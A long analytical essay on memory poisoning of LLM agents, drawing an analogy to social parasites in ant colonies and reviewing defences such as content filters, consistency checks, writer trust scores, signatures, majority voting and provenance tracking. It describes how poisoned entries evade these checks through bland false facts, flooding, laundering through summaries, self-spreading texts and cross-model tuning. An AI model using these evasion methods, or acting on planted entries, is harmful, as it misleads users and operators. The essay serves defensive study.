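*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested false entries that contained no commands, using Aegis, a memory system developed by Karunanidhi's company. Aegis's filter checks each entry's format, looks for passwords and known attack phrases, and can use a language model to judge the entry. It caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in a standard test and flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Karunanidhi then added 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists, which made up about 1.2 per cent of the memory. The filter rejected none of them, and the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 per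 cent.

A better filter would face the same problem. Suppose the note "the limit is 100 requests a minute" is true of one delivery company and false of another, but the text is identical. A filter that reads only the note must accept it in both cases or reject it in both. *SMSR* presents a related theorem that no fixed filter relying on content alone can guarantee protection against an attacker who can choose the wording. The theorem assumes the filter lets some relevant, fluent text through, since a filter that rejected everything would stop every attack. A model that already knows a fact can spot a false version of it, but agents mostly save things the model does not know.

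Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks more than an entry's wording. In its strictest version, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, how trustworthy its source is and whether it contradicts other entries. A second model checks whether the entry has manipulated the first. On three of the four models tested, the share of poisoned entries that got into memory fell from nearly all to an average of 15 per cent. On the fourth, a small Llama model, it was still 77 per cent. With another check at retrieval, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first three models and about 20 per cent on Llama. Most models became only slightly less useful. But the attackers did not know about the defence, and many of their entries would have changed how the agent handled email, a risk that is easier to recognise than a wrong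 playlist count.

Defences that rely on a model's judgement can also fail, either by rejecting every entry or by accepting poisoned ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-records agent that scored the trustworthiness of each candidate entry. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent rejected all 23 candidates, so it had no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries with perfect trust scores, 54 of which were poisoned.

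### Comparing entries with one another

A false entry that looks normal on its own may still conflict with other entries. A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for such conflicts. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), it retrieves several related entries, has the model reason from each one separately, and treats disagreement as a warning. It also stores the attacks it detects as lessons for later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits it with stopping more than 95 per cent of attacks while slowing the system by about 15 per cent.

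Later tests were less favourable. *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official checker on an agent that handles medical records. It flagged 72 to 81 per cent of the poisoned entries that the agent retrieved, but also 41 to 48 per cent of the honest ones. If 50 of every 1,000 retrieved entries were poisoned, a checker with rates near the middle of those ranges would flag about 38 poisoned entries and 428 honest ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be correct. Likewise, under the acceptance rule for ants, strictness mostly harms nestmates when intruders are rare.

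In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten genuine compliance documents and missed half of the false ones. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that, on a test of long conversations with no attack, A-MemGuard reduced the accuracy of an agent running GPT-5.6-terra from 50.2 to 38.1 per cent.

A simplified version did much better in *SMSR*, where only 3.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. It compared the agent's answer with the one the model gave without any memory, and used the second if they differed. But the questions were about an invented company whose policies the model knew nothing about, so the check would presumably have discarded true policies as well.

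Comparison is also impossible when the agent retrieves only one entry, so *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check in those cases. The request limit in the online shop is one such entry. An attacker can also create a false majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works when there are few poisoned entries but fails when the attacker floods the store with false entries that agree with each other.

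### Judging the writer

A store can also keep a score for each agent that writes to it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, tested a score of the form

trust = α/(α + β)

where α grows when an agent behaves well and β grows when it behaves badly. They start at 2 and 1, so a new agent has a score of 0.67. Good behaviour includes writing entries that prove consistent, and bad behaviour includes contradicting established entries or writing in sudden bursts. The software stops an agent from writing once its score falls below 0.3.

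In simulations with 200 operations per agent, honest agents ended with a score of about 0.95 and a consistently malicious agent with 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then turned malicious ended with 0.25. The system did not block any honest agents.

An agent that turns malicious late can still do a lot of damage before its score falls far enough. If every operation counted equally, 100 good ones would raise α to 102, and the agent could then write 237 bad entries before the next one took its score below 0.3. If each bad entry counted three times, the agent could still write 79.

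The score also depends on some other check to detect bad entries. A single plausible false note contradicts nothing and is not part of a burst, so it would not lower its writer's score. An honest agent that copies a false claim from a web page would keep its high score, which would give other agents more reason to trust the note.

### Looking for patterns across entries

An attacker who plants many entries may leave traces in the metadata, the stored details of who wrote each entry and when. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks each batch of retrieved entries for signs such as a shared writer or many entries written in a short time. It flags suspicious batches without calling a language model, sends borderline ones to a model acting as judge, and lets the rest pass.

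Across 12 coordinated attacks, several models and several data sets, this raised the median share of attacks caught from 30 to 100 per cent and needed about two thirds fewer calls to the judge. The method also limits the expected rate of false alarms to

α + 1/(N + 1)

where α is now an error rate that the defender chooses, and N is the number of examples used to calibrate the judge. In the tests, the limit was about 8.2 per cent. It should hold only if later honest batches resemble those examples. The method was designed for coordinated attacks, and one false note written on an ordinary Monday has no such pattern.

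Ahad and colleagues looked instead at which questions retrieved an entry. Their false documents had to influence three agents with different jobs, so they turned up in response to very different questions. No genuine document did, so this test separated false from genuine perfectly. But an attacker could write several narrower documents, one for each agent, and a real policy that applies to everyone might also turn up in response to very different questions.

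### Limiting what a few false entries can do

*SMSR* offers a guarantee that does not depend on recognising false entries. When the agent saves an entry, a server uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text, the session and the time, and attaches it to the entry. At retrieval, the software ignores entries without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from 93–100 per cent to zero. It did nothing against attackers who added entries by using the agent normally, because the server signed those entries too.

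For those attackers, the software retrieves the m entries closest to the question, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It does this n times and takes the majority answer. If t of the m entries are false, the chance that one draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, every draw with a false entry produces the attacker's answer. For an odd number of draws, the attacker then wins with probability

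δ = Σ C(n, i)(1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

With 20 entries, one of them false, and five repeated draws of five entries each, the chance that a single draw misses the false entry (p) is 15/20, or 0.75. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it (δ) is 10.4 per cent. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time. In a more realistic test, where the attacker talked to the agent and the agent itself wrote and signed the false entry, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent.

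The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot get the key or write entries without going through the signing server, and that few of the retrieved entries are false. Two false entries out of 20 raise the limit on the attack's success rate to 40.2 per cent, and three raise it to 68.4 per cent. The guarantee is also weaker when the store is small. With ten honest entries and one false one, the limit was 41.5 per cent and the attack succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time.

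The vote must group answers by meaning, because otherwise two identical false answers can beat three honest ones that each say "I don't know" in different words. *SMSR* uses a model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, which assumes that the model can recognise a malicious answer. The defence makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90 to 85 per cent.

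The defence protects agents from a lone false entry partly by making any lone entry hard to use, including a true one. If only one of the 20 entries contains the shop's request limit, that entry has a one in four chance of being in any draw, whether it is right or wrong.

### A signed note that is false

Suppose the shop's first agent gets the request limit from a web page instead of the delivery company's manual. The page lists 1,000 requests a minute, but the real limit is 100. The agent honestly copies the figure into the shared notes and signs the entry with a key that only it holds.

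On Tuesday, the second agent checks the signature and finds it valid. This proves that the first agent wrote the note and that nobody has changed it since. The second agent then writes code that sends up to ten times as many requests as the company accepts.

Now suppose the real limit had been 1,000. The first agent would have read the same page, written the same note and produced the same signature. The check succeeds in both cases, so

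P(valid signature | note is true)/P(valid signature | note is false) = 1/1 = 1

A result that is equally likely either way is no evidence about whether the note is true.

Signatures can still make a store more reliable. If the team's agents have written 900 entries, 45 of them false, and an outsider adds 100 false ones, 14.5 per cent of the store is false. Rejecting unsigned entries removes the outsider's 100 and reduces the share to 5 per cent, but the team's own 45 errors remain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about tamper-evident records, which can show that someone changed an entry but not whether its content is harmful.

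The second agent needs to know where the first one found the figure. If the note recorded the web page as its source, the second agent could treat the figure with caution or look in the manual.

### Restricting what untrusted text may cause

Some defences use this kind of provenance to limit what outside text can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model writes a plan from the user's request. Another reads outside material but cannot use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. A hidden instruction to send a file to a stranger can therefore fail even if no detector flags it. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and the agents completed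 about as many tasks as without it.

Karunanidhi points out that this approach does not address false information that an agent believes. The shop's agent could follow the right plan but use the wrong request limit. A rule against using outside figures would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from using the correct figure in the manual.

A gentler option is to rank outside material lower at retrieval. Aegis adds up weighted scores, mainly for an entry's similarity to the question and for how far the system trusts the channel it came through. An outside entry beats one from the user's own conversations if its advantage in similarity is greater than

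0.7 × w_t/w_s

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two channels. The default weights were 0.15 and 0.60, which gives 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements resembled the questions so closely that their advantage was 0.32, and the defence had no measurable effect.

Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy under attack improved from 30 to 47.5 per cent. But the new weights excluded nearly all outside material. In a test without poison, where the correct answers had come from outside, accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from outside, but has not tested this.

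*SAFE-Mem* assigns authority to each sentence instead of accepting or rejecting whole entries. On the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7 to 2.6 per cent, while the best content-based defence reduced it to 13.1 per cent. Whether software enforces provenance labels also matters. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites an experiment in which attackers could still exploit several small models that saw the labels as text, whereas a check on the tool calls withstood the attacks.

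### How provenance gets lost

Agents can lose track of where information came from during ordinary work. Dash and colleagues explain that a model summarising a long session cannot reliably identify the source of each statement, and is usually not told to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. A claim from a web page can therefore end up in the summary as if it were the agent's own knowledge.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that this threatens every agent that runs long sessions, even one without a separate memory. A program that chooses what to save can check each item, but a summariser has to process everything in the context. *MemLineage* (2026) adds that the result is a genuine summary by the agent's own model, so its text looks just like a summary of honest material. Errors can also arise without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work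 in which models writing to memory recorded permissions that nobody had given.

Saving the same information again can also hide its origin. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a false claim from the web never changed the answers of an agent that gave web content little weight. When a trusted tool read the claim and passed it on, the attack succeeded every time. Keeping the web's low trust rating attached to the claim brought the success rate back to zero. However, the agent also ignored a true correction from a source with a low rating.

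*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes that anything derived from several sources should be trusted no more than the least trusted of them. Only independent trusted sources or the user could raise that level of trust, so repeating a claim would not be enough. A computer check of all 3,270 reachable states of a simplified system found no way around these rules. However, one sentence from an untrusted web page could make a whole summary untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that treating all derived content this way could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

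Labels can also disappear between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a defence that tracks where data came from while an agent is working. When a document was stored and retrieved in a later session, FIDES lost the label in 101 of 110 cases, and all 101 attacks succeeded. Their own method stored the label with the document and removed certain instructions from outside documents when they were retrieved. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, but a summary saved as an internal document would still get past it.

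### How the model gets the blame

Investigators who can't trace a false entry may conclude that the model itself is faulty. Ahad and colleagues studied this with three agents that wrote reports using a shared store. The team added documents that looked like company policy, and these led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that should have been left out.

The researchers then applied three methods of tracing faults to 64 of these failures. The first attributed every failure to the model, the second attributed half to the model and half to the memory, and the third was inconclusive in every case. A company that followed the first method would retrain its model and leave the false document in the store, where it would cause the same failure again.

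The memory was the cause in all 64 cases, so this test does not show whether the first method can tell the two causes apart or always identifies the model as the cause. Ahad and colleagues also argue that a faulty model and a sound one with poisoned memory can produce identical records of behaviour, which is true if investigators look only at behaviour. But in 59 of 65 cases, the agent's written reasoning cited the false document, which would have given investigators a lead even though the document looked genuine.

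Defenders can test the memory by removing one entry at a time and running the agents again. If the failure stops, the missing entry probably caused it. This method found the false document in 21 of 24 usable cases and flagged no entry in 14 harmless cases. But someone must notice the failure first, and the test could miss two entries that contain the same false claim, because removing either one would leave the other in place.

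### Which false entries remain indistinguishable?

A defender that judges entries by content alone can often recognise commands, and sometimes claims that conflict with what it already knows. It cannot tell a plain false statement from a true one when the statement is about something it cannot look up, such as a request limit or a colleague's new address.

A defender can tell many of these statements apart by checking each entry's history. A missing signature, a burst of similar entries, or an unfamiliar web page as the source instead of the official manual is some reason for doubt. None of these proves that an entry is false, since honest agents also learn true things from unfamiliar pages. If a summary has erased the history, the defender must again judge the entry by its content alone.

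Some false entries have the same history as true ones. The official manual may be wrong, an attacker may have altered it, or a trusted colleague may have lied. The note would then have the right source, a valid signature and an unbroken record, and inspecting the memory store would not reveal the error. An agent may still be able to check the claim against the world, as the simulated ants do when they lay cautionary pheromone on a trail that has led to no food. The shop's agent could ask the delivery company about the limit. If an agent has no such check, as when a note records a preference that the absent user never expressed, it cannot tell the false entry from a true one, even with the entry's full history.

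## Which predictions from the insects hold for AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

Social parasites and poisoned notes both succeed when a receiver accepts them because they carry the right marks. That resemblance alone does not show that findings about ants will hold for AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that uses known similarities between two cases to infer a further similarity. In 1785, for instance, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

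The economist John Maynard Keynes gave names to the parts of such a comparison in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the first case but that nobody has yet established for the second. The philosopher Mary Hesse later set out the two cases in facing columns, which for insects and AI agents might begin like this:

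| Part of the analogy | Insect colony | Team of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Workers usually accept an animal that carries the colony's odour | Agents often act on entries that the store returns |
| Negative | An odour carries no record of who made it | Software can record who wrote an entry |
| Neutral | Varied colonies are harder for a parasite to copy | Varied agents may be harder to mislead |

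Counting the similarities between insect colonies and AI agents is a poor way to judge the comparison. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and resembled Antarctica less than it does today, but it was more likely to support life then, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

Hesse therefore looked at how the features within each column are connected. She required the known similarities to be causally linked to the predicted one in the better-known case. She also rejected an analogy if the other case turned out to lack an essential feature of the better-known one. For example, physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, which is conserved, but later found that heat is not conserved.

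The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted from them that pointed rods would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. The philosopher Paul Bartha instead asks for a clear connection of some kind in the first case and no known difference in the second case that would break it.

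A prediction from an analogy that passes this test is worth investigating, but experiments on AI agents are stronger evidence where they exist. Each of the five predictions below is supported if the results of those experiments match it, contradicted if they conflict with it, and untested if the experiments measured something else.

### Do the best forgeries take on the host's own marks?

In some insects, the connection between chemical resemblance and success in the host colony is well established. *Sceptobius* beetles cover themselves with their hosts' hydrocarbons and live unharmed in the nest, but when Naragon and colleagues disrupted the match, ants attacked the beetles. In *A mosaic of chemical coevolution in a large blue butterfly*, Nash, Als and colleagues found that Alcon blue caterpillars, which live off colonies of *Myrmica* ants, exploited the colonies more easily the closer their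 surface chemistry was to that of two host species.

A good chemical match is not always the deciding factor. Zemeitat, Coquilleau and colleagues (2025), in *Ant responses in a lycaenid-ant symbiosis*, concluded that surface compounds alone do not explain how ants respond to the caterpillars of another butterfly, *Jalmenus evagoras*, which the ants protect.

Three experiments suggest that a false entry works better once it carries an AI agent's own marks, such as its signature, its wording or a place in a file it trusts. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a false web claim succeeded only after a trusted tool had repeated it. The signatures in *SMSR* did not stop attackers who got the agent itself to write the entry. The action viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied spread best from the file that holds an agent's standing instructions.

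These results support the prediction, but they compare sources and storage places, so they provide little evidence about whether imitating an agent's writing style would help by itself.

*Sceptobius* has to collect its disguise from the ants, whereas an AI agent can put its own marks on a false claim by summarising what it has read. An attacker may therefore get a very good disguise for the claim without trying.

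### Do bland entries pass more easily than conspicuous ones?

Some parasites avoid attack by carrying very little odour. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Arms race between ant societies* reports that the most successful populations of one slave-making ant carry only tiny amounts of the chemicals that their hosts use to detect them.

An experiment that Esponda and Gordon discuss may help to explain why this works. Researchers added compounds to the odour of some ants, kept those ants together, and then introduced them to untreated nestmates. Groups of untreated ants attacked a treated ant more than groups of treated ants attacked an untreated one. Esponda and Gordon suggest that the treated ants had come to accept odours both with and without the new compounds, while the untreated ants detected something foreign. An extra compound may therefore give an intruder away when a missing one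 would not, although a faint odour did not protect the isolated silverfish.

Blandness does help a false entry past a filter. PromptArmor and Aegis's filter were both much worse at catching entries without an obvious command.

A bland entry that gets past the filter is often less effective than other attacks. In tests by Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw stored plausible false facts less often than any other kind of attack, and in HERMES such facts changed later sessions far less often than the most effective instructions did.

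The texts that spread from agent to agent were conspicuous rather than bland. Harmless beliefs spread better than harmful ones, but a harmless message, such as one about saving whales, can still be hard to miss. The language about resonance and persistence in the successful texts made them stand out, though Papadopoulos and colleagues doubt that it was strictly necessary.

The experiments therefore support the prediction for filters but contradict it for spread and, in some agents, for storage. This is probably because a beetle benefits when ants ignore it, but a note has no effect if agents ignore it. The most dangerous bland entry is one that supplies information the agent already needs, such as how many requests a delivery company accepts.

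### Does variety among hosts protect them?

A parasite that copies one colony's scent exactly should do badly in a colony that smells different. Nash and colleagues describe a continuing arms race between the Alcon blue butterfly and one of its host ants, *Myrmica rubra*, whose populations differ genetically. A second host, *M. ruginodis*, seems less able to keep up. According to National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies*, *M. ruginodis* queens travel farther and often mate with males from places without the butterfly, which dilutes any resistance.

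Nash also found at least one place where *M. rubra* smelled very different and had no contact with the butterfly. He thinks these ants may have escaped it by changing their odour. Jongepier and Foitzik found a greater variety of odours in the hosts of slave-making ants, which fits the same pattern.

Variety has limits as a defence, though. *Sceptobius* can take on any colony's odour by grooming its members. Variety inside a colony may even make its workers less strict about outsiders. In *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition System of Its Host*, Torres and Tsutsui (2016) studied a slave-making ant in Arizona that takes pupae from several colonies of *Formica altipetens*. Its captives therefore grow up among an unusual range of odours. *Parasitic ants alter how captive ants recognize nest mates* (2016) reports that the captives were more chemically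 diverse than free colonies and less aggressive towards outsiders.

For AI agents, the closest test is whether poison tuned to one model works on another. Yang and colleagues tuned their text on GPT-5.6-Luna, separately for each memory system, then used the same text on three other models. The table gives the share of later tasks that the poison affected:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
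|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

The poison was weaker in 12 of the 15 combinations with a new model, and the average share of tasks affected fell from about 30 per cent to 19 per cent. Switching models therefore gives some protection, but Yang and colleagues reasonably emphasise how much of the effect transferred. With Memora, the poison worked better on all three of the other models than on the one it was tuned for. Results for the untuned text on the new models would show whether the overall drop occurred because the poison was tuned for a different model or because the new models are harder to influence with any text.

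Against the viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, a network made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents would have been safer than a mixed one. The team calls the viruses brittle across models, which seems to favour variety, but only Sonnet was immune to the action viruses. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the team had tuned most of them. Sonnet was not immune simply because the viruses were tuned for another model, since the team could not make even a harmless self-spreading instruction work on it. Variety of personality did not help, as agents with a set character, such as a pirate, could still catch the action viruses.

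How much a resistant model protects the others also depends on how the agents share information. In a chain, the first agent that refuses to pass on a false message keeps it from reaching the agents after it. In a shared store, every agent can read the false entry directly, so an agent that rejects it protects only itself unless it also removes the entry or warns the rest.

Plain false claims seem to work without tuning. In the shared stores that Li and colleagues studied, all four model families nearly always repeated a false claim that nothing contradicted. The evidence therefore weakly supports the prediction for tuned instructions but contradicts it for false claims that agents cannot check.

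### Do defenders tolerate rare intruders when checking is costly?

Reeve's acceptance rule predicts that animals will be lenient when intruders are rare, and insects seem to adjust accordingly. *Postural analysis reveals persistent changes in paper wasp foundress behavioral state* cites several studies in which social insects that met more intruders became stricter and also attacked more of their own nestmates. But the trade-off between accepting nestmates and rejecting strangers is not fixed, since carpenter ants exposed to alarm pheromone became better at both.

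The rule itself applies to any receiver that makes both kinds of mistake, including an AI agent. The voting defence in *SMSR* gives rough figures for an example. It cut the success rate of one attack from 65 to 5 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90 to 85 per cent. Let q be the share of questions under attack, and let a successful attack do H times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer. If the extra computing is free, the defence is worth using when

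0.60qH > 0.05(1 − q)

If H is 1, the defence is worth using only when q is above 7.7 per cent, which means about one question in 13 is under attack. If H is 10, the threshold falls to about one question in 120. An operator who faced fewer attacks than the threshold would do better to tolerate them.

No one has tested whether operators or agents behave this way. A test would vary how often attacks occur and count both the poisoned entries that agents accept and the legitimate ones they reject. The nearest evidence is the short warning that stopped the action viruses. But that warning also included instructions on what to refuse, so the agents may have been cautious because of those instructions rather than because they expected more attacks.

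The prediction also has a weakness that matters more for AI, because an attacker who discovers that a defence is switched off can attack more often, whereas beetles do not become more common by learning that a colony is lenient. An operator who sets q from last month's attacks may therefore set it too low.

### Does faster decay of marks limit the harm?

The insect evidence for this prediction is weak to begin with, because Aswale and colleagues varied the evaporation of the false pheromone alone.

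Some poison in AI memory loses influence without being deleted. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of up to 60 mixed tasks. In four of them, the poison affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than it had in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15 per cent, probably because of its core memory.

But these entries had not expired. Newer ones were probably crowding them out of the results, as the added conversations did in the team's other test. An expiry date would remove true notes too, which the agent would have to learn again. Suppose the shop's agent gets its request limit from a web page that has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong each time the agent reads it. If the note lasts a year, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of having the wrong limit for 12 months, an average of 0.24 months. If the note expires every month,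 the agent reads the page 12 times a year, each time with a 2 per cent chance of having the wrong limit for a month, so the average is still 0.24 months.

In this example, expiry makes errors shorter but more frequent. The chance of at least one error during the year rises from 2 to about 22 per cent. Expiry would reduce the total time in error only if later readings were more reliable, for instance because someone had corrected the page.

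A false entry can also give rise to new ones that remain after it expires. With A-MEM and the tuned text, 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one poisoned entry that a later session had written or altered, compared with 40 per cent with the original text. Deleting the first entry on schedule would leave these later entries in place unless they inherited its expiry date. The prediction remains untested, and there is reason to doubt that expiry alone would help much.

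### Where the comparison breaks down

An odour can mark an animal as a nestmate, but it cannot convey a request as specific as a bank transfer. A one-line note in shared memory can contain its author's name, an instruction and a reason to follow it. This makes AI agents harder to defend, because the same kind of forgery can serve almost any purpose, whereas a parasitic *Lasius* queen needs both a disguise and a spray. However, commands are easier to detect than plain statements, which helps the defender.

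Text can also cause the agents that read it to copy it. Parasites reproduce too, but a *Sceptobius* beetle does not turn the ants it touches into parasites. A single message can reach a whole network this way, which again makes defence harder. The agents may not even need to be persuaded to copy it. Papadopoulos and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which the software did the copying, because a shared memory stored incoming text word for word. Where an agent has to do the copying, defenders can at least look for the instruction to pass the message on.

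Software has some defences that insect colonies lack. *Recognition in a Social Symbiosis* explains that a society can reduce recognition errors by making its marks more reliable or by improving how members judge them. A cryptographic signature is a far more reliable mark than an odour, which an outsider can pick up by rubbing against a colony member. Software can also keep dated copies of a memory store. Yang and colleagues identified the first poisoned entries by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the agent read the poison. A defender who knew which session to examine could do the same and restore the earlier copy, whereas a colony cannot restore an earlier odour.

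Rolling back a store also removes honest entries written since, and it does not recover money that an agent has already sent. Tracing what misled the agent can also be difficult. In one example from Memora, the search results contained only harmless facts, but a link from one of them brought the poisoned record into the agent's context. A log of the search results alone would not have shown that record.

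Attacks and defences can change faster among AI agents than among insects, which could help either side. Resistance takes generations to spread through an ant population, and interbreeding can dilute it, while an operator can add a warning to every agent's instructions in an afternoon. Attackers can work just as fast, and if they test their texts on practice tasks, as Yang and colleagues did, they lose almost nothing when one fails. A caterpillar with the wrong odour may die. Defence becomes easier for operators who keep all their agents up to date and harder for those who leave old ones running. The speed also weakens any prediction that relies on hosts and parasites having had thousands of years to adapt to each other.

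Many parasites need their hosts alive. *Sceptobius* dies within three days without ants, and *Megalomyrmex* defends the colony it feeds on. Someone who wants a single fraudulent payment has no such reason to spare the agent, so the worst attacks on AI agents are more destructive and the agents are harder to defend. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention strings of text that force a model to repeat them and leave it unable to do anything else, though such an attack is easy to notice.

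An attacker who wants lasting influence does need a working agent. When Yang and colleagues chose their tuned texts, they excluded any that made the agent fail too many ordinary tasks. In the main tests, replacing the original text with a tuned one still lowered the share of tasks completed from 72 to 61 per cent with A-MEM and from 69 to 54 per cent with Letta, but raised it with two other systems. An unexplained drop in performance could therefore be a useful but unreliable warning sign.

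Finally, ants in one colony largely share an interest in its survival, so a worker can generally trust a nestmate. Agents that share a store may work for different people. An agent with a valid signature and a good record may still have a reason to mislead the others, and their owners may disagree about which entries are harmful. The 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants presumably saw this as marketing. Separate owners have a motive to check one another's claims, but it is also harder to decide which of them may delete an entry. Overall, this difference makes defence harder, because proving that an agent belongs to the group doesn't show that it shares the others' goals.

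### Is the precedent worth using?

Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. The insect comparison is more useful as a conceptual analogy, a source of ideas about how deception works. Ants and AI agents both rely on a simple test because a thorough one would take too many resources, and under Reeve's rule, making that test stricter doesn't help against a perfect copy. This suggests looking less at suspicious wording and more at the moment when an agent marks an outside claim as its own, which is where several AI defences failed.

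The parasites also provide many examples of forgeries that fooled hosts with a strong interest in detecting them. Aswale and colleagues observed that research on robot swarms had generally assumed that every robot cooperates. Someone who knew about social parasites would have had reason to question that assumption earlier. Aswale and colleagues also conjectured that artificial systems modelled on insect trails would share the trails' fragility.

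The first argument for dropping the precedent is that the insect evidence is so varied that it usually offers a parallel to any finding about AI, or to the opposite finding. Army ants, for example, left alone some guests that were close mimics and some that were poor ones, but often attacked others of both kinds.

Engineers can also design defenses without studying the parasites, as Zhong and Evans did when they protected a network from forged packets. Where AI experiments exist, they provide success rates and false alarm rates, which studies of beetles cannot.

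An analogy can also keep researchers looking in the wrong place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought that atoms produced light much as tuning forks produce sound. They searched the light for matching patterns of frequencies, but quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. Researchers who compare AI memory to an insect colony may similarly assume that every false entry comes from an intruder. The shop's first agent belongs to the team, so a test of membership won't catch the wrong number it copies from a web page.

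These objections rule out using insects to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed or how well a defence will work, but they count less against using insects to choose experiments. Two of the five predictions remain untested, and both suggest practical studies. One study would vary how often attacks occur and count the honest entries that agents reject. The other would make true and false entries expire at the same rate.
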